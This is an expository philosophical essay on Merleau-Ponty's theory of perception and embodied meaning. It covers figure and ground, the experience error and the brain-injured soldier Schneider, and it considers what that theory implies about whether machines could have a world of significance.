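# Merleau-Ponty on embodied meaning, and whether machines can have a world of significance

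## Merleau-Ponty's question and the terms needed to follow it

Maurice Merleau-Ponty (1908–1961) was a French philosopher of perception and the body. He held that what people perceive already has meaning before they judge or interpret it, because they have bodies and act in a world. Later philosophers applied this claim to machines. If things have meaning only for a being that has a body and to which things matter, then a program that correctly labels a photograph of a chair may still lack something that a tired person has on walking into a room and seeing one. What the program would lack depends on what Merleau-Ponty meant by "meaning", "body" and "world", all of which he used in unusual ways.

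Merleau-Ponty studied at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, where he befriended Simone de Beauvoir, and served as an infantry lieutenant in 1939 and 1940. In 1945 he founded the journal *Les Temps Modernes* with Beauvoir and Jean-Paul Sartre, and in 1952 he became the youngest person ever elected to the chair of philosophy at the Collège de France. He spent much of his career arguing with Descartes about what seeing is, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Maurice Merleau-Ponty*, he died with Descartes' *Optics* open on his desk. Two of his books matter most for the question about machines. *The Structure of Behavior* (1942) deals with reflexes, animals and the place of mind in nature. *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), which is longer and better known, deals with how human beings perceive, move and speak.

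### Phenomenology and intentionality

Phenomenology is the description of experience as people live it, before science or theory explains it. The German philosopher Edmund Husserl founded the movement at the start of the twentieth century. A physicist would describe a cup of coffee by its mass and temperature, while a phenomenologist would start with the cup being within reach and still too hot to drink. This describes the cup as someone experiences it at breakfast, rather than that person's inner feelings.

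The movement's main concept is intentionality, the directedness of a mental state or act at something. The term has no special connection with doing things on purpose. To remember is to remember something, and to be afraid is to be afraid of something. Taylor Carman, in his foreword to the 2012 English translation, explains the idea with Husserl's example of an apple tree in a garden. Someone who looks at the tree sees a solid thing with a back and sides, even though only one surface faces them. The trunk looks strong, the apples look ripe or unripe, and the whole tree is familiar because they have seen such trees before. Husserl thought of the content of such an experience as something like the meaning of a sentence, while Merleau-Ponty, on Carman's reading, thought of it as the coherence that things have for a body that knows how to deal with them.

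He also took from Husserl a distinction between two sorts of intentionality. Act intentionality belongs to judgments and deliberate decisions, such as "that apple is ripe" and "I'll pick it". Operative intentionality is the directedness of perception, desire and movement before any explicit judgment. It includes what Merleau-Ponty calls motor intentionality, the body's way of aiming at things when it reaches or grasps. He compares operative intentionality to a text that our various kinds of knowledge try to translate into exact language. He thinks judgments come second, because they would have nothing to be about if perception had not already opened onto a world.

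His best everyday example is a painting that someone has taken down from a room. The people who live there can walk in and perceive that something has changed without knowing what. They had probably not thought "the painting is on the wall" for months, yet it was part of how the room looked to them. He also describes a person who is braced for a storm before it breaks, although they could not list the signs, and a person who does not notice a friend's loyalty until the friend withdraws it and leaves them off balance.

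He calls what things have in such cases *sens*, a French word that means both "meaning" and "direction" (a one-way street is a *sens unique*). The double meaning suits his view that a thing's meaning is partly the way it draws or turns a person dealing with it. He thought nobody could escape meaning of this kind, and wrote in his preface that we are "condemned to sense".

A skeptic can explain the missing painting differently. Perhaps the brain stored a picture of the room, compared it with the new one and detected the difference, all without the person noticing. The example shows that people perceive more than they explicitly judge, but it doesn't rule out a hidden process of sensing and inferring that produces the perception. Merleau-Ponty knew that he had to deal with such explanations, and he opened the book with the two that he thought had dominated philosophy and psychology.

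### Empiricism and intellectualism

Empiricists, in Merleau-Ponty's sense of the word, explain perception as built out of sensations, which are bare bits of color, sound or pressure, each produced by a stimulus on a sense organ and meaningless on its own. Meaning comes later, through association and memory. On this account, when I see an angry face, I project anger onto it because its outward signs resemble those I have noticed accompanying my own anger. Merleau-Ponty objects that this gets the experience wrong, because we see the anger in the face, just as we see that a street is gloomy or a gesture crude. A theory that treats all this as projection turns the human surroundings in which we spend nearly our whole lives into an illusion. He admits that the objection will not force empiricists to give in, since they can always construct an approximate equivalent from sensations and associations,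 or reply that they do not understand the description.

Intellectualists think the mind adds the meaning by judging. Their classic example comes from Descartes, who looks out of a window at people passing in the street. He says he sees only hats and coats, which might cover machines worked by springs. So, strictly speaking, he judges that people are there rather than seeing them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Maurice Merleau-Ponty* brings out an obvious difficulty, which is that Descartes takes seeing the hats and coats for granted. Seeing a dark shape as a coat is already seeing something meaningful, and the appeal to judgment has not explained how that happens.

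Merleau-Ponty also argues that if every perception that goes beyond the image on the retina counts as a judgment, then "see" no longer means anything different from "judge". Consider two boxes of the same cardboard, one large and one small. The large one looks heavier, and he says that he feels it in advance as heavier in his hand. An intellectualist has to redescribe this as a judgment about weight, since no weight has yet acted on the hand. The intellectualist must then explain how a person who sees a dog differs from one who hallucinates a dog, since both judge that a dog is there. The intellectualist will answer that the first person judges on the basis of good enough signs. Merleau-Ponty takes this as a concession, because signs that can justify a judgment must have had some sense before the judgment was made.

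This argument works best against psychologists who treat perception as an unconscious inference from sensations. Merleau-Ponty knew that philosophers in the Kantian tradition held a subtler position, in which there are no raw sensations and consciousness organizes its objects from the start. He objects that they cannot explain why perception is always limited to one viewpoint and one moment. On their view, these limits can only be a kind of ignorance, in which thought is not yet clear to itself.

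Merleau-Ponty found it most telling that neither empiricists nor intellectualists could explain attention. Someone hunting for the right word must have some idea of what they want, or they would not recognize it when it came, but they must also lack it, or they would not be looking. He argues that empiricists miss the first condition and intellectualists the second. For an empiricist, attention is like a searchlight passing over sensations that are already there, and nothing about any one sensation explains why attention stops on it. For an intellectualist, the mind already has the structure of every object, so no object can draw its attention more than another. Merleau-Ponty thinks both sides start by assuming a finished world in which every fact is settled. Empiricists treat that world as the cause of perception, while intellectualists treat it as what we are really thinking of when we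 perceive. Both then attribute its definiteness to experience, which is often vague and still taking shape.

Anyone who designs a machine that perceives will face this difficulty in practice, because the machine must pick out what matters now from everything it could consider.

### Matter, life and mind

*The Structure of Behavior* approaches the same problem through biology. Its stated goal is to understand "the relations of consciousness and nature". Merleau-Ponty starts with behavior because the notion is neutral between the mental and the physiological. A dog's pursuit of a rabbit, for example, is not purely one or the other. He asks what behavior is if it is not a chain of reflexes.

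He answered that it is a form, a concept he took from Gestalt psychology, the German school that studied how people perceive organized wholes. A form is a whole whose properties change when any single part changes, but stay the same when all the parts change together and keep their relations. A melody is the usual example. One wrong note spoils it, but moving every note up by the same interval leaves it intact. He described matter, life and mind as three levels of form, each resting on the one below and more integrated than it.

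At the level of matter, a drop of oil, for example, settles into the shape that best balances the forces on it. In a sense the drop solves a problem, but that problem comes from outside forces, whereas a living thing sets its own problems. It has what Merleau-Ponty calls vital norms, which are the conditions under which it functions well and its characteristic way of returning to them. Its surroundings therefore contain food, shelter and danger, which one could not find by examining the surroundings without considering the animal.

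In *Phenomenology of Perception* he illustrates the difference with an insect. If it loses a leg, it substitutes another, but if an experimenter only ties the leg down, it doesn't. Merleau-Ponty concludes that the animal is not pursuing a conscious goal with its legs as tools, since it would then switch legs whenever something blocked the action. He also denies that the loss simply triggers a ready-made safety mechanism. On his reading, the tied leg, unlike a missing one, still counts for the animal as part of how it moves toward its surroundings. The example is stronger evidence against a conscious goal than against a mechanism, because an engineer could build a circuit that responds to a dead nerve and ignores a stuck limb, and it would behave in the same way. To rule out the mechanism, he needs the broader argument of his earlier book, which used the physiology of his day to argue that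 even simple reactions depend on the state of the whole organism.

Mind is the level of tools, language and culture. It adds the ability to change one's point of view and to deal with possibilities as well as what is present. Merleau-Ponty thought that mind never becomes independent of the other two levels. Illness and fatigue can disrupt even the most refined thinking, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that the integration of mind with life and matter is always incomplete.

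### An environment and a world

The step from life to mind is also the step from having an environment to having a world. An organism's environment is its surroundings as organized by its vital needs. A world, in the fuller sense, also contains things that others see from other sides, and possibilities unrelated to any present need. Merleau-Ponty writes that a human being has "not merely a milieu (*Umwelt*), but also a world (*Welt*)". He used these terms loosely, and a few pages earlier he writes that an animal "has a world", meaning only that it has a practical grip on its situation.

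Merleau-Ponty's favorite animal example comes from the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler's experiments with chimpanzees, which he discussed in lectures quoted in *The Surplus of Signification* (Kee, 2020). A chimpanzee can use a box as a seat or as a ladder to reach fruit. Merleau-Ponty considers this real intelligence because the animal gives the box a new meaning. But the chimpanzee sees the box as a seat at one time and a ladder at another, never as one thing with two uses. A human who breaks off a branch to use as a stick still sees a branch that has become a stick, and could see it as firewood a moment later. On this account, only the human recognizes a thing that stays the same through its different uses.

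Kee finds that later evidence supports the contrast only in part. Merleau-Ponty also believed that a chimpanzee needs to have the tool and the goal in view together. Kee counters with the primatologist Frans de Waal's account of a chimpanzee that carried a fifteen-pound stone for more than half a kilometer and then used it to crack nuts. The claim about the box has more support. The psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that chimpanzees can follow what another chimpanzee sees or knows, but do not compare that view with their own as two views of one thing. Children begin to do this at around four or five, when they start to pass tests that require them to understand that someone else holds a false belief. Kee concludes that Merleau-Ponty slightly exaggerated the gap, and that the human ability develops in steps from capacities that infants share with apes.

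Merleau-Ponty described a scale of behavior that runs from fixed instinctive responses, typical of ants and toads, through the learning of signals, to the symbolic behavior of humans. He placed species along it by what is most typical of them, without sharply separating them. He did set a lower limit. Kee reports that in lectures of the early 1950s, Merleau-Ponty refused to count an amoeba's reactions as behavior and accused biologists who did so of projecting human categories onto it.

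### Five questions for any system

Merleau-Ponty's work suggests five questions about whether something has a world of significance, though he never proposed a test for this himself. The questions apply equally to a brain-injured soldier, a blind man with a cane, a robot, and a language model.

1. Do things show up for the system as already relevant, or has a designer fixed what is relevant? This comes from the argument about attention. A system that needs someone else to tell it what to look for has borrowed its sense of what matters.
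2. Does its own past activity change how things show up? The missing painting disturbs the people who live in the room. A first-time visitor notices nothing.
3. Does it act from a body? Merleau-Ponty writes that for a living being "having a body means being united with a definite milieu", so a casing with sensors attached may not be enough.
4. Is anything at stake for the system itself? The insect can do well or badly by its own norms, and the drop of oil cannot.
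5. Can it go beyond the given situation to possible ones and to new meanings? The branch that has become a stick, and might yet be firewood, is the model here.

The answers need not agree with one another. The toad Merleau-Ponty describes, for example, acts from a body, and its life is at stake. But it does not rework its situation into other possible ones, and its instinctive responses leave little room for learning. It is harder to say whether things are relevant to the toad in its own right, because its species, rather than a designer or the individual toad, fixed what counts as prey. Merleau-Ponty would still say that the toad has an environment.

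## A white patch on a plain background: the argument that perception already has meaning

*Phenomenology of Perception* opens with a much simpler example than a toad's surroundings. Merleau-Ponty asks the reader to consider a white patch on an even background (p. 4 of Donald Landes's 2012 translation). The patch is neither desirable nor threatening, and it is about the least that a person can see. If it already has meaning, empiricists will struggle to find the meaningless sensations from which they think perception starts.

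### The patch and its border

The patch looks like a figure lying on a background. Its color seems denser and more solid than the color around it. We see the line where the two colors meet as the patch's edge, although on the paper that line touches the background just as much. The background seems to continue under the patch, as a tablecloth does under a plate.

Merleau-Ponty says that each part "announces more than it contains". A short stretch of the patch's edge looks like the edge of something and leads on to the rest of the outline. The strip of background beside it looks like part of a surface that continues out of sight. He concludes that even this elementary perception is "already charged with a sense".

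He then considers the objection that even if we do not sense the figure and its background as a whole, we surely sense each point of them. He replies that a point must also stand out from something. If I concentrate on a speck in the middle of the patch, the speck becomes a small figure and the rest of the patch becomes its ground. However far I narrow my attention, I never arrive at a pure impression, and a perfectly uniform field would give me nothing to perceive. He concludes that a pure impression is "imperceptible", and therefore inconceivable as a moment of perception.

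Ten pages later, Merleau-Ponty argues in the other direction and tries to build a figure out of impressions. Given three points on a curved outline, an empiricist has only three separate positions. The eye can learn to pass between them more quickly, but that still gives three positions and no curve. Adding that the points remind the viewer of circles seen before doesn't help, because on this theory those circles were also just collections of positions.

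Merleau-Ponty mentions in passing that even chimpanzees and chickens perceive relationships rather than absolute values. The evidence came from Wolfgang Köhler, who trained hens to take grain from the darker of two gray papers. When he paired that paper with a new, even darker one, the hens mostly chose the new one.

The claim about uniform fields is less secure. Psychologists can produce a nearly uniform field by covering a person's eyes with halved ping-pong balls under even light. People usually report seeing a fog of light, though after some minutes some report that they have stopped seeing altogether. Merleau-Ponty knew of similar cases. On page 3 he offers the gray that surrounds him when he closes his eyes as a hint of what pure sensing might be. But he would not count it as perception, because he treats the figure on a ground as "the very definition of the perceptual phenomenon".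 This makes his conclusion hard to refute, but it also makes it partly a decision about how to use the word "perception".

### The experience error

Merleau-Ponty denies that we sense simple qualities, such as red, just as he denies that we sense bare impressions. His example on page 5 is a red patch on a rug. A shadow lies across the patch, which looks red only because the viewer takes the shadow into account in perceiving it. If the patch were small enough, it would have no definite color. Its red is also a "wooly red", an observation he takes from Sartre's *The Imaginary*. A carpet and a fire engine might match the same square on a paint chart, but the carpet's red looks soft and the fire engine's looks hard.

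Merleau-Ponty thinks it seems obvious that we sense plain red because we make what psychologists call the "experience error", which is to assume that whatever we know to be in things must also be in our consciousness of them. In making this error, he writes, "we build perception out of the perceived." For example, because the carpet's color can be measured at every point, we assume that seeing the carpet means having a small sensation of red for every point.

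We can easily make this error about the edge of the visual field. Vision fades out there into a region that Merleau-Ponty finds hard to describe, except that it is neither black nor gray. We might instead expect to see a sharply bounded picture surrounded by black, because only part of the scene casts an image on the retina. Similarly, I can see that a crystal has a regular shape without having counted its sides, so my perception doesn't contain a definite number of sides even though the crystal has one. I can also know a face well without ever having noticed the color of the eyes.

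He says the same, more controversially, about the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look different because one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has them reversed. Merleau-Ponty says the lines look neither equal nor unequal, because each belongs to its own setting and nothing in natural perception measures one against the other. This seems too strong, since people asked which line is longer answer at once and mostly agree. He could reply that the question makes them start measuring.

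Physiologists had their own form of the error, the "constancy hypothesis" that the same stimulus at the same point of a sense organ always produces the same elementary sensation. When someone's experience didn't match the hypothesis, they said that the person had failed to notice the sensation or had misjudged it. In an endnote, Merleau-Ponty admits that no single experiment could refute the hypothesis, because its defenders can always suppose another unnoticed sensation. He rejects it because it gets in the way of understanding what people actually see, which is a fair reason to prefer a different description but doesn't disprove the hypothesis.

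### Does organization amount to meaning?

A critic could accept all of this and still deny that it has anything to do with meaning, because figure and ground might be mere organization, which a short program can produce. Suppose a digital image shows a bright patch on a dark background. The program marks every pixel above a certain brightness, then groups touching marked pixels into one region and touching unmarked pixels into another. It labels the region that reaches the edge of the image "ground" and the enclosed region "figure", and it assigns the border to the figure. One more line of code can fill in the ground behind the figure to record that the background continues there. The program now has a counterpart for nearly everything in Merleau-Ponty's description.

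The program will also mislabel some pictures. Given a picture of a white wall with a round window open onto the night, and with the brightness test reversed, it will label the night a dark disk stuck on the wall. A person sees a hole, with the border belonging to the wall and the darkness continuing behind it. The programmer decided that enclosed regions are figures, and the program can't discover that this rule fails for windows. A better program could use depth or motion to label windows correctly. But when a person sees the edge of the patch as an edge, this prepares them for what they will find if they follow it, come closer or try to pick the patch up. The program's labels don't prepare it for anything unless someone connects them to a camera that moves or an arm that reaches.

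On pages 17 and 18, Merleau-Ponty gives another example to show what organization involves for a perceiver. He is walking along a beach toward a ship that has run aground, and its mast and funnel blend into the forest behind the dunes. As he gets closer, he feels that the look of things is about to change. Then he suddenly sees the mast and funnel as part of the ship. He notices only afterward that they were the same color as the rest of it, and wonders how he missed this. He argues that the similarity could not have led him to group them with the ship, because he noticed it only after he had done so.

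An engineer will answer that the perceiver's brain may have registered the similarity before he noticed it. The example can't rule this out, but it adds to the white patch the unease he felt before the scene changed. The new arrangement resolved that unease. Nothing in the program corresponds to this, even if it also changes its labels when the camera gets closer.

Merleau-Ponty argues that memories of ships are not enough to give the scene its meaning, because it must already look somewhat like a ship to call up those memories rather than memories of trees. He cites Kurt Gottschaldt's 1926 experiments with simple shapes hidden in more complex drawings. People found the hidden shape about as easily after five exposures as after 540, but those actively looking for a hidden figure did better than those who were not. These results count against the idea that repetition alone puts meaning into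 perception. They do not show that someone who had never come across a ship would see one on the beach, and Merleau-Ponty doesn't think that person would. He thinks the past works as a background to the present scene, rather than as a stock of pictures added to it.

The white patch has meaning in a thin sense, in that each part refers to the rest. It has hardly any significance, since it doesn't matter to anyone. Merleau-Ponty believed that such simple cases differ from richer ones only in degree. The example of the patch doesn't establish this, and a critic can reasonably say that the program has reproduced meaning in the thin sense but not significance.

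### What might come before meaning

Carman and Hansen (2006), in *Sensation, Judgment, and the Phenomenal Field*, observe that theorists of perception kept relying on empiricist and intellectualist models long after 1945. Some had good arguments, and *Vision and Mind* (Noë and Thompson, 2002) reprints two of them, an essay by the philosopher Christopher Peacocke and part of *Vision* by the neuroscientist David Marr, alongside selections from Merleau-Ponty.

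Peacocke defends sensation with the example of two trees of the same height beside a straight road, one a hundred yards away and the other two hundred. They look the same height, yet in a sense the nearer one takes up more of the visual field. Peacocke infers that an experience has sensational properties as well as a content that represents the world. His position is hard for Merleau-Ponty to attack because it doesn't require these properties ever to occur on their own. Color and extent are different things, even though nobody can see a color without some extent. Likewise, perception may have a sensory component even though no one can perceive a pure sensation by itself.

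A phenomenologist will say that the larger patch appears only when the viewer stops looking at trees and looks as a painter does, with one eye shut and a thumb held up. Merleau-Ponty quotes the Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka to this effect. Koffka called sensations artificial products, though not arbitrary ones, because they are the last pieces into which an "analytical attitude" can divide a natural whole. On this view, the painter has a new perception, with its own figure and ground, rather than uncovering an ingredient of the old one. But Peacocke can ask why the analysis gives everyone the same result every time if nothing in the original experience corresponded to it. Koffka's claim that sensations are not arbitrary partly supports this objection.

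Marr raises a different challenge. On his account, the first stages of vision measure changes in brightness across the image and mark edges and blobs, and later stages work out the distance and slope of surfaces. None of this requires knowledge of what the objects are. He was struck by the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington's descriptions of patients with damage to the left parietal lobe. Many could not name an object or say what it was for, but they could convey that they saw its shape correctly, even from an unusual angle.

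These patients still see whole things with edges and hidden sides, so they don't contradict the claim about the white patch. Merleau-Ponty never said that the patch's meaning lay in its name or use. No one sees the brightness changes that Marr's first stage measures, so they are not the pure sensations that Merleau-Ponty declared imperceptible. But if Marr is right, processes that have no meaning for anyone help to produce meaningful perceptions. Merleau-Ponty's argument about what a person can perceive doesn't address this possibility. He argued separately, from studies of nerve and brain injury, that the nervous system constitutes the outside world rather than copying it. Marr also thought that the visual system constructs what we see, and that it does so by computation.

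### "Condemned to meaning"

The preface, which Merleau-Ponty wrote after the rest of the book, extends the claim from perception to everything people do. In Colin Smith's translation, he writes that "because we are in the world, we are condemned to meaning" (p. xxii). Landes translates the phrase as "condemned to sense" (pp. lxxxiii–lxxxiv). Landes prefers "sense" because it keeps some of the double meaning of *sens*, and he reserves "meaning" for *vouloir dire*, literally "to want to say". "Meaning" can suggest that life has a purpose or a message. "Sense" more easily conveys the more modest idea that whatever we do has a direction and some bearing on our situation, even if we intended nothing by it.

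This fits the passage leading up to the sentence, in which Merleau-Ponty imagines that he has fallen silent and thinks he is only tired, while a politician thinks he has merely produced a suitable platitude. Merleau-Ponty says that the silence and the platitude immediately take on a meaning, because weariness and ready-made phrases express a lack of interest, which is already a position on the matter at hand. If I am too tired to speak when a colleague is being treated unfairly at a meeting, the others will remember that I didn't speak.

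The example is less persuasive when the tiredness comes from influenza. My silence still has consequences, and people still have to interpret it, but it needn't express any attitude toward my colleague. Merleau-Ponty deliberately conflates the meaning an act acquires among other people with the stance it expresses. He did so because he thought there are no pure accidents in human existence. In his view, people take up what happens to them and make it part of a life or a history, though one can doubt that they always succeed.

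Readers in 1945 would have heard in Merleau-Ponty's phrase "condemned to meaning" an echo of Sartre, who had written two years earlier that human beings are "condemned to be free". Tameri's *Existential Primer* contrasts the two phrases. Sartre meant that we cannot stop choosing, since refusing to choose is also a choice. Merleau-Ponty uses the same wording but shifts the emphasis away from choice. I did not choose what my silence would mean, and I can't cancel that meaning by announcing that I meant nothing. In the last chapter of the book, he argues that freedom always starts from a situation that already has meaning before we decide anything.

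We can't escape meaning, but things can still fail to make sense. Merleau-Ponty says that calling the world rational means that perspectives fit together, perceptions confirm one another and a meaning emerges. This happens all the time, but nothing ensures that it will continue, and in Smith's words it has "no guarantee in being". He compares history to a drama but doesn't know whether it has an ending. Tolley (2010) quotes his complaint that intellectualists cannot account for the nonsense and contingency in our experience, which strongly suggests he didn't think that everything we meet makes sense.

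If we are condemned to sense, it is unclear how experience can contain nonsense. Philosophy Talk's *Merleau-Ponty and Perception* raises a good test case, in which someone wakes in the middle of the night and cannot make sense of what they see. On Merleau-Ponty's principles, this person still sees a dark shape over there, near or far, and is bothered that they can't tell what it is, so they have not fallen back on raw sensations. The shape may soon turn out to be a coat on a door, or it may stay a puzzle. Merleau-Ponty insists that we treat the indeterminate as "a positive phenomenon", which has its own character and is more than a lack of information.

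### Three claims, and what follows about machines

The argument from the white patch to the conclusion that machines cannot have meaning involves three claims, each stronger than the one before, and it is easy to move from one to the next without noticing.

1. Everything human beings perceive has meaning for them.
2. That meaning depends on their having the bodies they have.
3. Nothing can have meaning for a being that lacks a living body.

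The patch, the rug and the ship support the first claim but do little for the second, although words such as "underneath" and "closer" hint at it. Merleau-Ponty offers some physiological evidence on page 9. After certain injuries to the organs of touch, a person can make up for lost sensitivity by exploring more energetically with the hand, so what they feel depends partly on how they move. He makes his main case in Part One of the book, on the body. *Merleau-Ponty and Naive Realism* quotes the sentence on page 209 in which he draws the connection: "The theory of the body is already a theory of perception."

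The third claim does not follow from the first two. All human walking depends on bones, but insects walk without any. Extending the claim from human beings to every possible being requires a further premise, that nothing else could do what the living body does for us. A description of human experience can't establish this premise, because it covers only cases in which the body is present. One could instead define meaning as whatever living bodies give to things, but then machines would lack it by definition, and we would still have to ask the interesting question in other terms.

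Whether Merleau-Ponty has the missing premise depends on what sort of theory he was proposing. In *Merleau-Ponty's Transcendental Theory of Perception*, the philosopher Gardner distinguishes two readings. Many philosophers of mind treat Merleau-Ponty's book as a set of arguments about perceptual experience, open to correction by psychology. On this reading, the theory describes how human beings perceive and leaves the third claim open. Gardner thinks this reading is mistaken and that Merleau-Ponty is doing transcendental philosophy in the tradition of Kant, asking what must be true for there to be a world of objects at all. That could in principle support a conclusion about any being with a world. But in Gardner's view the theory is also a form of idealism, in which reality is not in itself the way objective thought represents it. Anyone who used the theory to argue that machines can't have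 a world of significance would therefore have to accept a good deal of metaphysics.

Gardner also reports an objection from the philosopher Thomas Baldwin to Merleau-Ponty's argument that scientists cannot fully explain perception because all science rests on it. Baldwin points out that a naturalist will see a confusion here, since science may still be able to explain perception even if our knowledge starts with it. Scientists successfully study eyes, for example, while relying on their own. Gardner answers that the objection assumes the psychological reading. If so, a reader unconvinced by the idealism has no reason to think that machines in particular must fail.

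The description of human experience is still useful because it shows what a machine would need in order to perceive as we do. It also helps us avoid two bad inferences. The first is a form of the experience error. When a vision program draws a green box around a pedestrian, the person watching sees a pedestrian picked out from a street, and may suppose that the program perceives the same figure. The second is that the program cannot perceive anything because it only receives numbers. This doesn't follow, since the retina only receives light, and the constancy hypothesis failed because its defenders tried to infer what people see from what reaches the sense organ. Merleau-Ponty comes close to the second inference himself on page 16, where he complains that empiricists turn the mind into "a calculating machine that does not know why its results are true". He was arguing about minds, and he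 assumes without argument that calculating machines understand nothing.

We also can't start from our own experience when we study a machine, so the evidence has to come from what it does and how it works. Merleau-Ponty accepted such evidence for the hens. Yet a circuit with two light sensors can also pick out the darker of two papers, even when it has never measured one of them. If the hen perceives a relation and the circuit does not, something other than the choice of paper must separate them, and one difference is that the hen is looking for food.

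## Schneider, the brain-injured soldier: what the body contributes to meaning

Johann Schneider, a German soldier with a head wound, could reach at once for the place where a mosquito was biting him. When a doctor touched him and asked him to point to the spot, he first had to move about to find it. In both cases the same arm reaches the same patch of skin, so, as with the hen and the circuit, we can't tell from the outward result what made it possible. Merleau-Ponty discussed the case for more than thirty pages in *Phenomenology of Perception*, arguing that the body contributes something to meaning that neither sensation nor judgment can supply.

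### What Schneider could and could not do

On 4 June 1915, splinters from a mine hit Schneider, a 24-year-old soldier who had worked as a miner, in the back of the head. He lay unconscious for four days. The following February he entered a hospital for brain injuries in Frankfurt, where the psychologist Adhémar Gelb and the neurologist Kurt Goldstein examined him. They and their colleagues published more than 400 journal pages of studies about him between 1918 and 1932, according to Frisch's German account of the case and its critics, *Die Suche der Neuropsychologie nach sich selbst* (2015).

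In everyday life, Schneider seemed at most a little slow to recognize objects and words. But he could not recognize them at all when a tachistoscope showed them for a fraction of a second. Gelb and Goldstein found that he recognized things by unknowingly tracing their outlines with small head movements. When they prevented these movements, he could describe only patches of color. He could not read a word with a few thin lines drawn across it, because he could not tell which strokes to follow. They diagnosed visual agnosia, an inability to recognize what one sees even though basic vision is largely intact.

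His sense of his own body was also unusual. With his eyes closed, he could feel a touch but not say where it was, and he could not distinguish two points of contact even when they were eight centimeters apart. If someone asked him to move his arm, he first moved his whole body, then gradually narrowed the movement until he had "found" the arm. To draw a circle in the air, he tried various lines and curves until one happened to be round, then recognized it and promptly finished it. Yet he could take out a handkerchief and blow his nose, or strike a match and light a lamp, with his eyes closed and even on request. He made wallets for a living and produced about three-quarters as much as an ordinary worker.

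Goldstein called using a handkerchief or a match a concrete movement, meaning a habitual movement that belongs to an actual situation. Drawing a circle in the air at a doctor's request is an abstract movement, because it belongs to no such situation. The distinction has little to do with difficulty, since sewing a wallet is a concrete movement but is harder than bending a finger on request.

Schneider could act out some gestures, but only by becoming fully absorbed in them. When he pretended to comb his hair, his other hand held an imaginary mirror. When he saluted, he added the other outward signs of respect. A healthy person who salutes for an experimenter is playing at being a soldier and makes only the gesture that matters. Schneider couldn't play in this way, and if someone reminded him that he was taking part in an experiment, he could no longer make the gestures.

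The same narrowness showed in the rest of his life. He never went for a walk, only on errands, and he did not recognize Goldstein's house when he passed it unless he had set out to go there. He never sang or whistled of his own accord. If someone brought a dish to the table, he didn't wonder where it had come from. He had to work out step by step analogies that others grasp at once, such as that light is to a lamp what heat is to a stove. The philosopher Aron Gurwitsch, who worked with Goldstein in the 1920s and later introduced Merleau-Ponty to Goldstein's research, remembered that Schneider was beside himself when he found his toothbrush leaning the wrong way in its glass.

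### Why neither the senses nor judgment explains the pattern

The obvious explanation for Schneider's other difficulties is his damaged vision, since he could make abstract movements if he watched the limb. Perhaps these movements require a mental picture of the limb and its path, which he could not form, while habitual movements need only touch and the feeling of one's muscles.

Merleau-Ponty replies that patients with injuries to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, also had trouble pointing, and that there was no reason to think their vision was the main problem. He also describes a patient who could knock on a door within reach but could not make the gesture of knocking when the door was slightly too far away, even though his eyes were open and fixed on it. A door that is out of reach is still something to knock on for a healthy person, but for this patient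 it was no longer something he could act on.

Goldstein attributed the same failure to vision, arguing that the patient saw too poorly to guide a movement that did not end in contact. Merleau-Ponty admits that the facts allow either interpretation. He then claims, more ambitiously, that causal explanation is the wrong tool here, because sight, touch and movement are not separate components of behavior. Schneider's injury, for example, changed his touch as well as his sight, so his touch is not what healthy touch would be without sight. This is a good reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from one patient, but it doesn't rule out causal explanations. Researchers can compare patients with different injuries, as Merleau-Ponty himself does with the cerebellar patients.

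Intellectualists argue instead that to point to a place, one must treat it as an object at a distance, and so as something one can name and think about. They conclude that Schneider has lost this ability to objectify, which they call the "symbolic function", and that his concrete movements are merely reflexes.

Merleau-Ponty rejects the appeal to reflexes because Schneider's arm makes the same movement when he reaches for a tool on his bench as it would if he stretched it out on request. If nerve circuits are enough to explain the first movement, they should also be able to produce the second. A mosquito and a doctor's ruler can press on the same point of skin, but the two touches differ in what they mean to him. Jensen (2009), in *Motor Intentionality and the Case of Schneider*, adds that Schneider could carry out habitual actions on request, with no bite or itch to trigger a reflex.

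Schneider also still understood what people asked of him. He could tell when his attempted circle was going wrong and make use of a lucky success. In Merleau-Ponty's terms, the instruction had an "intellectual signification" for him but no "motor signification". He knew what a circle was, and his arm could make one, but his knowledge did not get his arm moving.

Jensen explains how Schneider's case challenges the intellectualist view of action, on which an intention first represents what to do and the body then carries it out. If Schneider can reach for his nose without a representation of its location that would also let him point to it, then deliberate action doesn't require such a representation. His attempt at a circle suggests that representing the goal isn't sufficient either, even when the body is physically able to achieve it. The first conclusion is easier to resist. According to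 Jensen, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez holds that Schneider represents the location of his body in two ways, one for grasping and one for pointing. On this view, action can still depend on representation, but knowing where something is need not be a single piece of knowledge available for every use.

Healthy people have a mild version of the same difficulty. You can scratch an itch on your back immediately, but if you ask someone else to do it, you have to give directions such as "left a bit, now up", and you often get them wrong.

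Schneider recognized objects the way intellectualists think everyone does, by judging from signs. When his doctors showed him a fountain pen with the clip hidden, he reported something black, blue and bright, shaped like a stick, perhaps an instrument of some kind. After they turned the clip toward him, he decided it must be a pencil or a fountain pen and touched the vest pocket where such things go. Descartes thought everyone sees people in the street this way. Razavi (2023), in *From substitute to supplement*, considers this comparison a particularly sharp criticism of intellectualism, because it makes the theory a description of the illness rather than of healthy perception.

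### Motor intentionality and the intentional arc

Merleau-Ponty concludes that something must exist between a movement as a physical process and the thought of that movement. He calls it motor intentionality and describes it as "an anticipation or a grasp of the result assured by the body itself". He calls it intentional because the movement is directed at something and can succeed or fail, but the person doesn't need to form a plan first and then apply it to an arm.

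Merleau-Ponty's example is beckoning to a friend across the street. I direct the gesture toward my friend, and if he hangs back, it becomes impatient without my deciding to change it. I can also bend my forearm in the same way as an exercise, but then I direct the movement at my arm. Healthy people switch easily between the two, while Schneider could manage the exercise only indirectly.

This is what Merleau-Ponty means when he says that we move our lived body, the one we act from, and never our objective body, the bones and muscles that a doctor examines. Schneider experienced the bite as a place to scratch and didn't need to locate it on a map of his skin. For him, the leather on his workbench was there "to be cut". Merleau-Ponty writes that consciousness is in the first place a matter of "I can" rather than "I think". In Schneider's case, this means that what he could do with his hands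 shaped what he found in front of him.

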